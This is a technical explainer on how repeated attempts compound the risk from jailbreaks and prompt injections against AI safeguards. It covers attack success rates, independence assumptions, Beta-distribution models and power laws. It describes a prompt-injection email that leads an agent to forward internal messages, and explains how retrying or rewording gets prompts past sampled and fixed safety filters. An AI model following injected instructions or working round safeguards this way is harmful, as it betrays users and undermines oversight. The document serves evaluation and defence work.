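# Independence assumptions in estimating risk from repeated attempts against AI safeguards

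## Repeated attempts and the formula for compounding success rates

AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and banning accounts. All of these safeguards let some attacks through. Testers usually report the success rate per attempt, say one in a hundred, but an attacker who fails can try again, and a script can try thousands of times. The cumulative risk depends on both the success rate and how the outcome of one attempt relates to the outcome of the next. The usual shortcut is to treat attempts as independent, like rolls of a die, which can badly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

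The two relevant kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input, normally written by the model's own user, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending messages) will read while it works for someone else. The AI company Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model). An email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked.

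### What an attack success rate counts

Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which their own staff or outsiders working with them attack the system before real attackers do. One attempt consists of a prompt, the system's response and a verdict from a judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful.

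*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of attacks that succeed as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a statistician treats the survival rate in a clinical trial. That probability depends on the range of harmful goals, the means open to the attacker and the definition of success. Changing any of these changes the probability, even if the model stays the same. "This model has a 1% attack success rate" is therefore shorthand for a statement that also specifies the goals, the means and the definition of success.

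An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write ASR@1 for the rate with one attempt per request and ASR@N for the rate with N attempts. A request here means the harmful goal, not the wording used to pursue it. ASR@k is the probability, averaged over requests, that at least one of k attempts on a request succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this is a share of requests, not of responses. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests collects 5,000 responses but only 50 outcomes, and a request with one successful attempt counts the same as a request with ninety.

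Rates with different k answer different questions. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to setting one treatment's two-year survival rate against another's three-year rate. The mistake can reverse a ranking. On the open-weight model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one based on fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points. The rewording attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, though, and the fictional one a single response. When both could produce at most five, rewording fell 50 points behind. (The researchers also cut the number of separate searches that the rewording attack ran, so the response limit may not explain the whole swing.)

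The formula also counts at least one success in k attempts as a success overall. This suits an attacker who needs only one good answer, and it is usually the right criterion for the risk to a safeguard. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on how erratically jailbreaks succeed, instead measures how reliable an attack is by counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. Under that rule, the success rate falls as k grows.

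### Deriving the formula

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. The attacker comes away with nothing only if all k attempts fail. If a failure leaves the chances of the next attempt exactly where they were, two failures in a row have probability (1 − p)(1 − p), and k failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

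P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, the formula gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 50% in 69 and 63% in 100. Under its assumptions, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts is more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who makes 100. A campaign is all the attempts that one attacker makes toward one goal. Campaigns of 100 attempts average one success, but only 63% have any, because about 26% have two or more and 37% have none. When p is small, the result depends mainly on the product of k and p, so 1,000 attempts at 0.1% also give about 63%.

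A test that makes each request only once can easily miss a small per-attempt success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, in their original wording and without a jailbreak. With one response per request, a language-model judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, the same judge found at least one success on half of the requests. If every request had the same per-attempt rate, a rate of about 0.7% would produce that result. At that rate, a single pass over the 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

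Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, because judging errors also compound. If a judge wrongly scores 1% of harmless responses as successes, independently each time, then after 100 failed attempts on each request it will have marked 63% of the requests as broken. In the same experiment, a cruder judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases scored all 50 requests as broken.

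The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same p and that no outcome carries information about any other. Either assumption can fail without the other. Nguyen and colleagues give the same formula and warn that it may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty.

If success rates differ between attempts but the outcomes are still independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k). Using the average rate for every attempt gives an answer that is too low, because the chance of at least one success is higher when the same total probability is concentrated in one attempt than when it is spread evenly. For example, if 99 attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success and one has a 50.5% chance, the average is 1%, but the campaign succeeds 70% of the time rather than the 63% calculated from the average.

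The compounding formula produces larger errors when the outcome of one attempt gives information about the others. Suppose that, in a list of 100 requests, one always works on a given model and the other 99 never do. An attacker picks one at random and tries it 100 times. Before the campaign starts, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. But the first result determines all the rest, so the whole campaign also has a 1% chance of success. The formula is wrong here even though every attempt has the same success rate.

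### The conditional success rate

There is a version of the formula that needs neither assumption. Let h_j be the conditional success rate at attempt j: the probability that attempt j succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. Then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_k),

or 1 − ∏(1 − h_j) for short. This holds under any kind of dependence, because it only applies the definition of conditional probability k times. Actuaries do the same sum when they work out the chance of living to 80: they multiply the chances of surviving each year among people who were alive when that year began.

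The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies when h_j, the success rate on attempt j after all earlier attempts have failed, equals p at every attempt. If a tester measures p on first attempts and compounds it, the result overstates the risk when h_j falls as failures accumulate and understates it when h_j rises. This rate tends to fall when requests differ in difficulty, because the requests that have not succeeded after many attempts are mostly the hard ones. It can rise when the attacker learns from failures.

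Conditional rates can be calculated from ASR figures published for several values of k. The rate at attempt k is the increase in ASR from k − 1 to k attempts, divided by the share of requests still unbroken after k − 1. If a source reports only a few values of k, the same reasoning gives an average rate for each interval between them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections broke Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. Compounding 4.7% over 100 attempts would give 99%. The implied conditional rate starts at 4.7%, then averages about 3.9% over attempts 2 to 10 and only about 0.65% over attempts 11 to 100. No single p can reproduce this curve. A constant 1% would match the figure for 100 attempts but would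 give 9.6% for 10 attempts, less than a third of the 33.6% Gray Swan measured.

A newer benchmark from the same firm has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Compounding the single-attempt rate would predict 38%.

The assumption of constant rates can also be checked without extrapolation. If each attack method had its own fixed p, the method with the higher p would stay ahead at every k, so their curves would never cross. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text of a prompt had a lower ASR@1 than a more elaborate method called ADV-LLM but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The conditional rate for at least one of the two methods must therefore have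 changed across attempts.

### Limits that hold without independence

The conditional rates are often unknown. Even without knowing how the attempts depend on one another, someone who knows each attempt's probability of success can put bounds on the chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is at least as large as the highest single-attempt probability, and it is no larger than the sum of all the probabilities or 100%, whichever is smaller. The sum is an upper limit because it counts every successful campaign at least once and counts campaigns with several successes several times.

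| Attempts, each at 1% | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 95.1% | 100% |

For 100 attempts at 1%, the limits run from 1% to 100%, which is close to no information. They can't be tightened without further assumptions, because real attacks can reach both limits. Take the list of 100 requests with one weak entry, and three campaigns in which each attempt, viewed in advance, has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who picks one entry at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds 1% of the time, because after one failure the conditional rate drops to zero. An attacker who shuffles the list and tries each entry once is certain to succeed, because the conditional rate rises after each failure, to 1/99, then 1/98, and eventually to 1 when one entry is left. An attacker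 who picks an entry at random before every attempt, regardless of earlier picks, succeeds 63% of the time, because the conditional rate stays at 1%.

The table also shows that when the total risk is small, the estimate that assumes independence is near the top of the possible range. At 10 attempts, that estimate is 9.6%, while dependence could make the risk as low as 1% but no higher than 10%. Wrongly assuming independence will therefore rarely understate the risk by much when failures are rare and attempts are few, provided that the individual probabilities are right.

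That proviso matters when attackers learn from earlier attempts. The limits use each attempt's chance of success as assessed before the campaign begins, including the effect of anything the attacker will have learned by that attempt. If practice will raise the chance of success on the fiftieth attempt to 10%, the sum must use 10% for that attempt. Multiplying a 1% success rate measured on first attempts by 100 is therefore not a valid way to compute an upper limit for such a campaign.

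### Four things people multiply over

People compound success rates over at least four things: repeats of one request, different requests, different attackers, and layers of safeguards. The algebra looks similar in each case, but the definition of failure and the likely form of dependence differ.

ASR@k measures repeated attempts at the same goal against the same system, perhaps in new wording. The outcome can vary because the attack may involve chance, models normally choose their words partly at random, and some judges vary too. Feng and colleagues model each attempt as a fresh run through all three stages.

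When a success rate is averaged over different requests, compounding it can overstate an attacker's chance of achieving a particular goal. In one test in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 prompt-injection scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 without its extra injection detectors (and with an older model answering more than half of the requests), 2.68% of all attempts succeeded. Compounding that rate over 200 attempts gives 99.6%, but the attacker broke only 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 67.5%. The 99.6% figure applies to someone who would accept any of the 40 outcomes and picks a scenario at random before each try, because their chance of success is 2.68% every time. Someone who needs one particular outcome has a 67.5% chance on average, though in practice success is nearly certain for some goals and very unlikely for others.

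When repeated attempts involve different attackers or victims, the number of successes matters as well as whether any attempt succeeds. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox is read by an agent with a 1% chance of obeying the email, the expected number of compromised agents is ten, whether or not their responses are independent. The spread around ten does depend on independence. If the responses are independent, at least one agent will almost certainly obey, and the total will usually be near ten. If all the agents run the same model and react identically, there is a 99% chance that none is compromised and a 1% chance that all thousand are. The shared weakness therefore looks safer when judged by the probability of at least one incident, even though it makes a very large incident more likely.

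When safeguards are layered, an attacker has to get past every layer, so the calculation multiplies success probabilities instead of failure probabilities. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated. Without that assumption, the combined miss rate can be anything from zero, when each layer catches whatever the other lets through, to 10%, when both miss the same attacks. Positive correlation lowers the chance that at least one of many equally likely attempts succeeds, but raises the chance that an attack gets through every layer. Anthropic's Opus 5 card describes one layer that inspects data coming into the agent and another that checks its outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". Because the layers work at different points, an attack has to beat both, but only measurement can show whether attacks that beat one are also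 unusually likely to beat the other.

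## What makes two attempts on the same request independent

An attacker who repeats a request a hundred times may be making a hundred separate attempts or the same one each time, depending on what changes between tries. The attacker can reword the prompt, the model can sample a different reply, and the safeguard or the judge can return a different verdict. If the prompt and random seed are fixed and the filter is deterministic, every try gives the same result as the first.

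Most real cases fall in between, and whether attempts are independent then depends on which success rate the tester knows. Suppose some wordings of a request work fairly often and others never do. Repeated attempts with one wording are independent if the tester knows that wording's own success rate. But testers usually know only an average over wordings, and then the attempts aren't independent, because each failure is evidence that this wording is one that never works.

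### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the model picks each token with its computed probability, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. A seed fixes the random numbers used to make the picks, so the same prompt with the same seed should produce the same reply.

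In practice, replies vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the replies diverge from there. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same traffic, but no single user controls the traffic.

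This noise varies widely between models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, all five replies were identical for 73.4% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B but for 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked two models harmless questions through a commercial service at temperature 0. Repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

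Noise from the server gives an attacker some fresh chances, but it usually changes only the wording of the response, not the outcome. On Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, the text varied for more than four requests in five, but the judge's label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) changed for only 9.2%. At temperature 1, the label changed for 22.8%.

Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, between 18% and 28% of requests changed label, depending on the model. But the average falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. Larsen broke the results down by topic for Llama 3.1 8B and found that requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm hardly varied.

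The judge also adds randomness. Larsen's judge, itself a language model, labeled the two replies differently in 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 replies and 0.44% of such pairs from Llama. At least 9 of the 81 label changes on Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

### One attempt copied a hundred times

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the extreme case in their own data for *Depth, Not Breadth*, which tested how well safeguards for open-weight models hold up against repeated attempts. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests for every combination of attack, safeguard and model. One attack always turned a given request into the same prompt, and they ran the model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 attempts at each request differed only through server noise.

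The researchers noticed the problem only when they counted the different prompts the attack had submitted per request and found just one. Reading the responses would not have exposed it, because each was a genuine response from the model. They then audited 95 sets of stored results and found the same defect in several earlier rounds of testing, wherever the attack produced a fixed prompt. They raised the temperature to 1 for every attack and reran all the tests.

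The single-attempt success rates from the faulty runs were still valid, because copies of one attempt still show how often that attempt works. The figures for at least one success in a hundred attempts were invalid, because an attacker facing a normally configured model gets a hundred separate attempts rather than copies of one. In a later comparison on an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 96 of 100 requests at temperature 1 and 83 at temperature 0.

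Zhang and colleagues propose routinely checking for repeated responses by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over requests. With a hundred attempts per request, the score ranges from 0.01 if all the responses to each request are identical to 1 if they are all different. After the repair, their main tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00. They recommend treating a low score as a warning rather than an error. A filter that blocks a prompt sends the same refusal every time, and a model that refuses firmly tends to repeat itself, so a strict cut-off would throw out the results for the strongest safeguards.

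A high score is weaker evidence than a low one because the check can detect copied attempts but can't establish that the attempts were independent. Larsen's results for Qwen 2.5 show that responses can differ on most requests while the decision to refuse stays the same.

### Verdicts an attacker can redraw

Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful prompts. The first has an independent 1% chance of missing any harmful prompt on each try. The second always misses the same 1% of prompts and catches the rest. A test that sends each prompt once would measure a miss rate of about 1% for both. But an attacker who picks a harmful prompt at random and sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting past the first filter at least once, and only a 1% chance of getting past the second. Repetition helps against the first filter because each try has a new chance of success, and the attacker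 needs only one.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues worked this out for image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They called it the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. One defense they studied adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They made a deterministic version by using the same noise every time. The random version's accuracy fell steadily with more attempts, while the deterministic version's did not change.

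Removing the randomness can make a defense less accurate under attack. Lucas and colleagues also tested a defense that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model. Against a strong attack, the original defense got 88% of images right, while a version with a single fixed noise pattern got 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised that to 83%.

The same issue arises when a safeguard relies on a language model's verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared two such safeguards. SAGE prompts the model to assess the request and then answer it in the same response, so the verdict comes from the same random sampling as the answer. SelfDefend uses a separate model, always run at temperature 0, to assess the request. For each request, the researchers sent the same prompt a hundred times, first with the main model at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0. They counted the requests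 for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Requests broken out of 100, at temperature 1 → 0 | No safeguard | SAGE (sampled verdict) | SelfDefend (fixed verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Without sampling, SAGE failed on far fewer requests on the three smaller models, and the proportional drop was much larger than for the unprotected model or for SelfDefend. On the 70B model, there are too few data to distinguish the two safeguards. Lowering the temperature also changes which replies the model favours, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sampling. Still, Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable case for their advice to screen requests in a separate, deterministic step.

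A fixed verdict doesn't always protect better, though. At temperature 1, SelfDefend lost more requests than SAGE on both Gemma and Qwen. Repeating a blocked prompt won't get it past a fixed filter, but a prompt that the filter misses once will get past it every time.

Single-attempt figures do not show how well a safeguard withstands repeated attempts. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while LlamaGuard-3, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6% with the help of the model's own refusals. After a hundred attempts per request, SAGE had failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10, a difference too small to rank them. Compounding the single-attempt rates would have predicted about 21 such requests for SAGE and 99 for the classifier.

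Out of 10,000 attempts, SAGE let through about 23, or roughly two for each request the attacker broke. The classifier let through about 444, or some 44 per broken request. Most of the classifier's failures didn't increase the number of broken requests, because the attacker had already succeeded on those requests.

The classifier's verdicts show the mechanism more directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed prompt got past LlamaGuard-3 on all 100 attempts for 10 requests, on none for 86, and on some for the remaining 4. To get a different verdict from such a filter, an attacker has to change the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used an attack that changed the prompt on every attempt, at least one prompt got through for 53 requests, compared with 14 for the fixed prompt. This happened even though only 2.6% of the varied prompts passed, against 13.2% of attempts with the fixed prompt. However, the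 model gave a harmful answer for only 16 of those 53 requests.

A count of distinct prompts can overstate the number of independent attempts, because varying the text helps an attacker only if it affects something that the particular classifier responds to. The researchers compared two ways of generating about a hundred different prompts per request. Against a filter built on the classifier WildGuard, the first method got at least one prompt through for 93 requests and the second for 67. Against LlamaGuard-3, the first succeeded for 53 requests and the second for 86.

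### Dividing attempts between wordings and completions

An attacker can therefore use attempts to try new wordings or to get more completions (fresh replies from the model) from the same wording. An experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) gives some idea of how much each contributes. Prompts that had succeeded once were each sent another hundred times. At temperature 1, the text prompts worked again only 30% of the time on average, the image prompts 25% and the audio prompts 15%. At temperature 0, a prompt tended to work either nearly always or nearly never. So at ordinary settings, the wording determines the probability of success, and whether a particular attempt succeeds depends on the model's sampling.

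The combined chance of success takes two steps to derive. Let p be the success rate for completions of one wording, and let p vary from one wording to the next. If the attacker draws M completions of that wording, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M. The attacker doesn't know p in advance, so the chance that a randomly chosen wording fails M times is the average of this quantity over wordings, written E(1 − p)^M. With N wordings chosen independently, every one of them has to fail, so for a single request

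P(at least one success) = 1 − [E(1 − p)^M]^N.

When M is 1, this reduces to the ordinary compounding formula with the average success rate in place of p. When N is 1, the result is lower than that formula gives, unless all wordings have the same success rate.

Suppose half the wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 10%. Ten attempts can be divided as follows:

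| Wordings | Completions of each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 56% |
| 5 | 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |

An attacker who reuses a single wording can never have more than a 50% chance of success, no matter how many completions they draw, because half the time the wording is useless. The chance that a completion succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed, falls from 10% on the first completion to 2.4% on the tenth, since a wording that has failed nine times is probably one of the bad ones. With a new wording each time, it stays at 10%. The correlation between the outcomes of two completions of the same wording is only about 0.11, yet this mild dependence lowers the chance of success in ten attempts by 20 percentage points.

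Under these assumptions, a fixed number of attempts with new wordings is always at least as good as the same number of repeats. But the formula assumes that every attempt takes the same effort and that every wording is picked at random, and neither is true of attackers who work to improve their prompts.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) accounted for computing use in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They tested five automated attacks that refine a prompt step by step, using 100 requests and four open-weight models of at most 8 billion parameters. One refinement step took as much computing as 35 to 392 extra completions, depending on the attack. Yet the usual practice was to use almost all the computing on refinement and then test the final prompt with a single completion at temperature 0. Shifting some of that computing to extra completions raised success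 rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing the total.

Drawing more completions also changed which model looked safer. After 250 steps of one attack, a single completion succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 completions, the figures were 87% and 79%. A tester who drew one completion per request would have chosen Gemma, even though it was the less safe model when attackers could retry.

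Sampling more completions of the same prompt has diminishing returns, as the formula suggests. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues broke 46% of requests with 50 completions of the unmodified prompt and only 65% with 1,000. This implies that each of the last 950 attempts had, on average, about a 0.05% chance of success, given that all earlier ones had failed. Fifty completions of a refined prompt broke 84%.

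They found little difference between drawing all the completions from the final prompt and spreading them over the prompts from every stage of refinement, whereas in the example above spreading them out helped a good deal. This is probably because successive prompts in these attacks are revisions of one another rather than independent picks. For most of the attacks, refinement hardly improved the prompts. If neighbouring wordings have nearly the same success rate, the formula gives about the same answer however the completions are split.

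### Any success or every success

All of these calculations count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Monteuuis and colleagues instead use an all-k rule, which counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent given the request's success rate p, this happens with probability p^k. The expected score over a set of requests is then the average of p^k, compared with the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k under the usual rule.

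The two scores can be far apart. A request that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.0006% chance of succeeding all ten times. As k grows, the first score approaches the share of requests that can ever succeed, and the second approaches the share that always succeed, so a request that succeeds only sometimes ends up counting toward the first score but not the second.

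In experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, moving from one evaluation to ten lowered the reported success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The decline vanished when they set the judge's temperature to 0. The repeated evaluations evidently reflected changes in the judge's verdict, not differences between fresh attempts at the request, so the decline doesn't show that many jailbreaks had worked by luck. The size of the decline is uncertain because the paper gives its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

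Counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength, because a safeguard that fails on half of all attempts would score as almost perfect after ten. A noisy judge inflates the count of broken requests under the usual rule, where one success is enough, but can deflate it under this rule, where one successful attempt mistakenly marked as a failure keeps the request from being counted.

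## Why cumulative success grows more slowly than the average rate suggests

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt on one in ten requests and no chance on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, and compounding that over 100 attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because 100 attempts will almost certainly break a vulnerable request but can't break any of the others. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance is still about 10%, while the compounded estimate rises to 99.996%.

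In this example, attempts on any one request are independent and have a constant success rate. The error comes from putting the average success rate across requests into a formula that holds for a single request. Since requests nearly always differ in difficulty, the same error affects most extrapolations of ASR@k from a single-attempt rate.

### Compounding first and averaging second

To calculate ASR@k correctly, a tester has to compute 1 − (1 − p)^k for each request and then average the results. The shortcut averages the rates first and compounds afterwards. The order matters because (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts at a request fail, is a convex function of p. Its graph drops steeply when p is near zero and then flattens out, so it lies below the straight line between any two of its points.

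If two requests each have a success rate of 1% per attempt, each has a 37% chance of remaining unbroken after 100 attempts. If the rates are instead 0% and 2%, the average is still 1%, but the first request's chance of remaining unbroken rises by 63 percentage points, to 100%, while the second's falls by only 23 points, to 13%. The average chance of a break therefore drops from 63% to 43%.

Jensen's inequality is the general rule: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Writing E for the average over requests, E(1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − E p)^k, and so

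ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − E p)^k.

The two sides are equal only if k is 1 or every request has the same success rate. With two attempts, the gap equals the variance of the success rate across requests.

So if each request has its own fixed rate, the compounded average is an upper limit on ASR@k. The lower limit is the average rate, which applies when every request either always works or never does. For 100 attempts at an average of 1%, ASR@100 must lie between 1% and 63%, compared with 1% to 100% without any assumption about dependence. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed 63%, because the rate on each request is no longer fixed.

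The earlier result, that using an average rate gives too low an answer, applies when success rates differ between attempts within one campaign, where the attacker is sure to benefit from the strong attempts. When the rates differ between requests instead, the strong attempts all fall on the same few requests. Most of them are wasted because the safeguards would have failed on those requests anyway, and an attacker who has picked a hard request gets none of them.

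### A Beta distribution of success rates

Real requests vary in difficulty rather than dividing neatly into weak and unbreakable ones. Researchers commonly describe this variation with a Beta distribution over p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The distribution has two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so a large share of requests almost never work.

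Feng and colleagues assume that each request's success rate comes from a Beta distribution and that attempts on a request are independent once its rate is fixed. This makes the conditional success rate easy to derive. Before the first attempt, the expected rate for a randomly chosen request is α/(α + β). A failure is evidence that the request is a hard one, and by Bayes' rule the distribution for that request becomes Beta(α, β + 1). After j − 1 failures it is Beta(α, β + j − 1), and the mean of that distribution is the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

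h_j = α/(α + β + j − 1).

Putting these rates into the general formula from the first section gives

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_k).

Feng and colleagues reach the same result by averaging (1 − p)^k over the distribution directly. They write the product as a ratio of gamma functions, which extend the factorial to numbers that aren't whole.

With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average rate is again 1%, and h_j is 0.1/(9 + j).

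| Attempts so far | Compounding the 1% average | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Chance that the next attempt works if all have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 0.091% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 37.3% | 0.0099% |

In this distribution, about two thirds of requests have a success rate below 0.1%, and a third have a rate below one in a million. Only about 2% have a rate above 10%. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy requests and then make very slow progress on the rest. ASR@k reaches 50% at around 10,000 attempts and 69% at a million.

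The conditional rate falls a hundredfold over the first thousand attempts because the mix of unbroken requests changes, while each request's own rate stays the same. The correlation between two attempts on the same randomly chosen request is only 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.09, but it lowers the chance of success within 100 attempts from 63% under independence to 22%.

Measuring at a higher k before compounding doesn't remove the problem. A tester who found 21.7% cumulative success at 100 attempts could work backwards to a constant rate of about 0.24% per attempt. Compounding that rate over 1,000 attempts gives 91%, whereas the Beta model gives 37%.

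An awkward implication of the Beta model is that every request breaks given enough attempts, because no request has a success rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension for cases where a filter or a firm refusal makes some requests truly unbreakable. A share π of requests has a success rate of zero and the rest follow the Beta distribution, so ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. The example at the start of this section is such a case, with π at 90%.

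### One request or a new one each time

This applies to an attacker who keeps trying the same request. If the attacker instead picks a new request at random before each attempt, compounding the average rate gives the correct cumulative success rate, however much the requests differ. This is because each attempt has the average chance of success, and a failure on one request is no evidence about the next.

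Feng and colleagues work out the chance of at least one success in k attempts for both cases. For fresh requests, it is 1 − (β/(α + β))^k, the ordinary formula with the average rate in it. For repeated attempts on one request, it is the product above. With Beta(0.1, 9.9) and 100 attempts, the chance is 63% for fresh requests and 22% for repeated attempts on one request.

An attacker can also do something in between. The calculation is the same as for wordings and completions in the previous section, with requests in place of wordings:

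| Requests tried | Attempts at each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |

For someone with one goal in mind, only the first row is relevant.

Feng and colleagues considered live traffic, where harmful prompts arrive mixed with harmless ones. If all the harmful prompts are attempts at the same request, a stream of N prompts with a harmful share s contains roughly N × s attempts. Under the same Beta distribution, a stream of 1,000 prompts, a tenth of them harmful, would have about a 22% chance of containing a success. If each harmful prompt were an attempt at a new, randomly chosen request, the chance would be 63%.

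A company therefore has to decide which risk it is estimating. The chance that any user gets a prohibited answer is close to the fresh-request case if users want many different things. The chance that one persistent user gets a particular answer follows the repeated-request curve. In this example, using the fresh-request figure for the persistent user would overstate the risk almost threefold, and the reverse error would understate it by the same factor. The fresh-request formula also assumes that requests are chosen independently, so it doesn't apply if a thousand users all want the same thing, because their attempts are repeats of one request.

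### How hard requests produce power laws

In 2024, two research groups measured how success grows when a model or an attacker gets many tries and needs only one to work, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Brown and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics and coding problems over and over. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* covered repeated attacks using text, images and audio. For most models, both groups found that the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts:

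−log(average success rate at k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. Once the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken. With b at 0.5, for example, making four times as many attempts halves that share.

If attempts on a single request are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that the request remains unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This declines exponentially, so it eventually falls below any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that it is therefore odd for the average over many such requests to decline much more slowly.

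They attribute this to the hardest requests, which almost entirely determine the average at large k. After k attempts, requests with success rates far above 1/k have almost certainly broken, and those with rates far below 1/k almost certainly have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with a rate below 1/k. If the density of success rates p near zero is C × p^(b − 1) for some constant C, the share of requests with a rate below x is (C/b) × x^b. Setting x to 1/k makes the unbroken share proportional to k^(−b), a power law.

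Schaeffer and colleagues prove the precise version. If the density near zero behaves like C × p^(b − 1) with b above zero, then for large k

−log(ASR@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove the converse, under mild technical conditions: if success follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b − 1). A small b means that a large share of requests have success rates very close to zero. At b = 1 the density is flat near zero, and above 1 it shrinks to nothing there.

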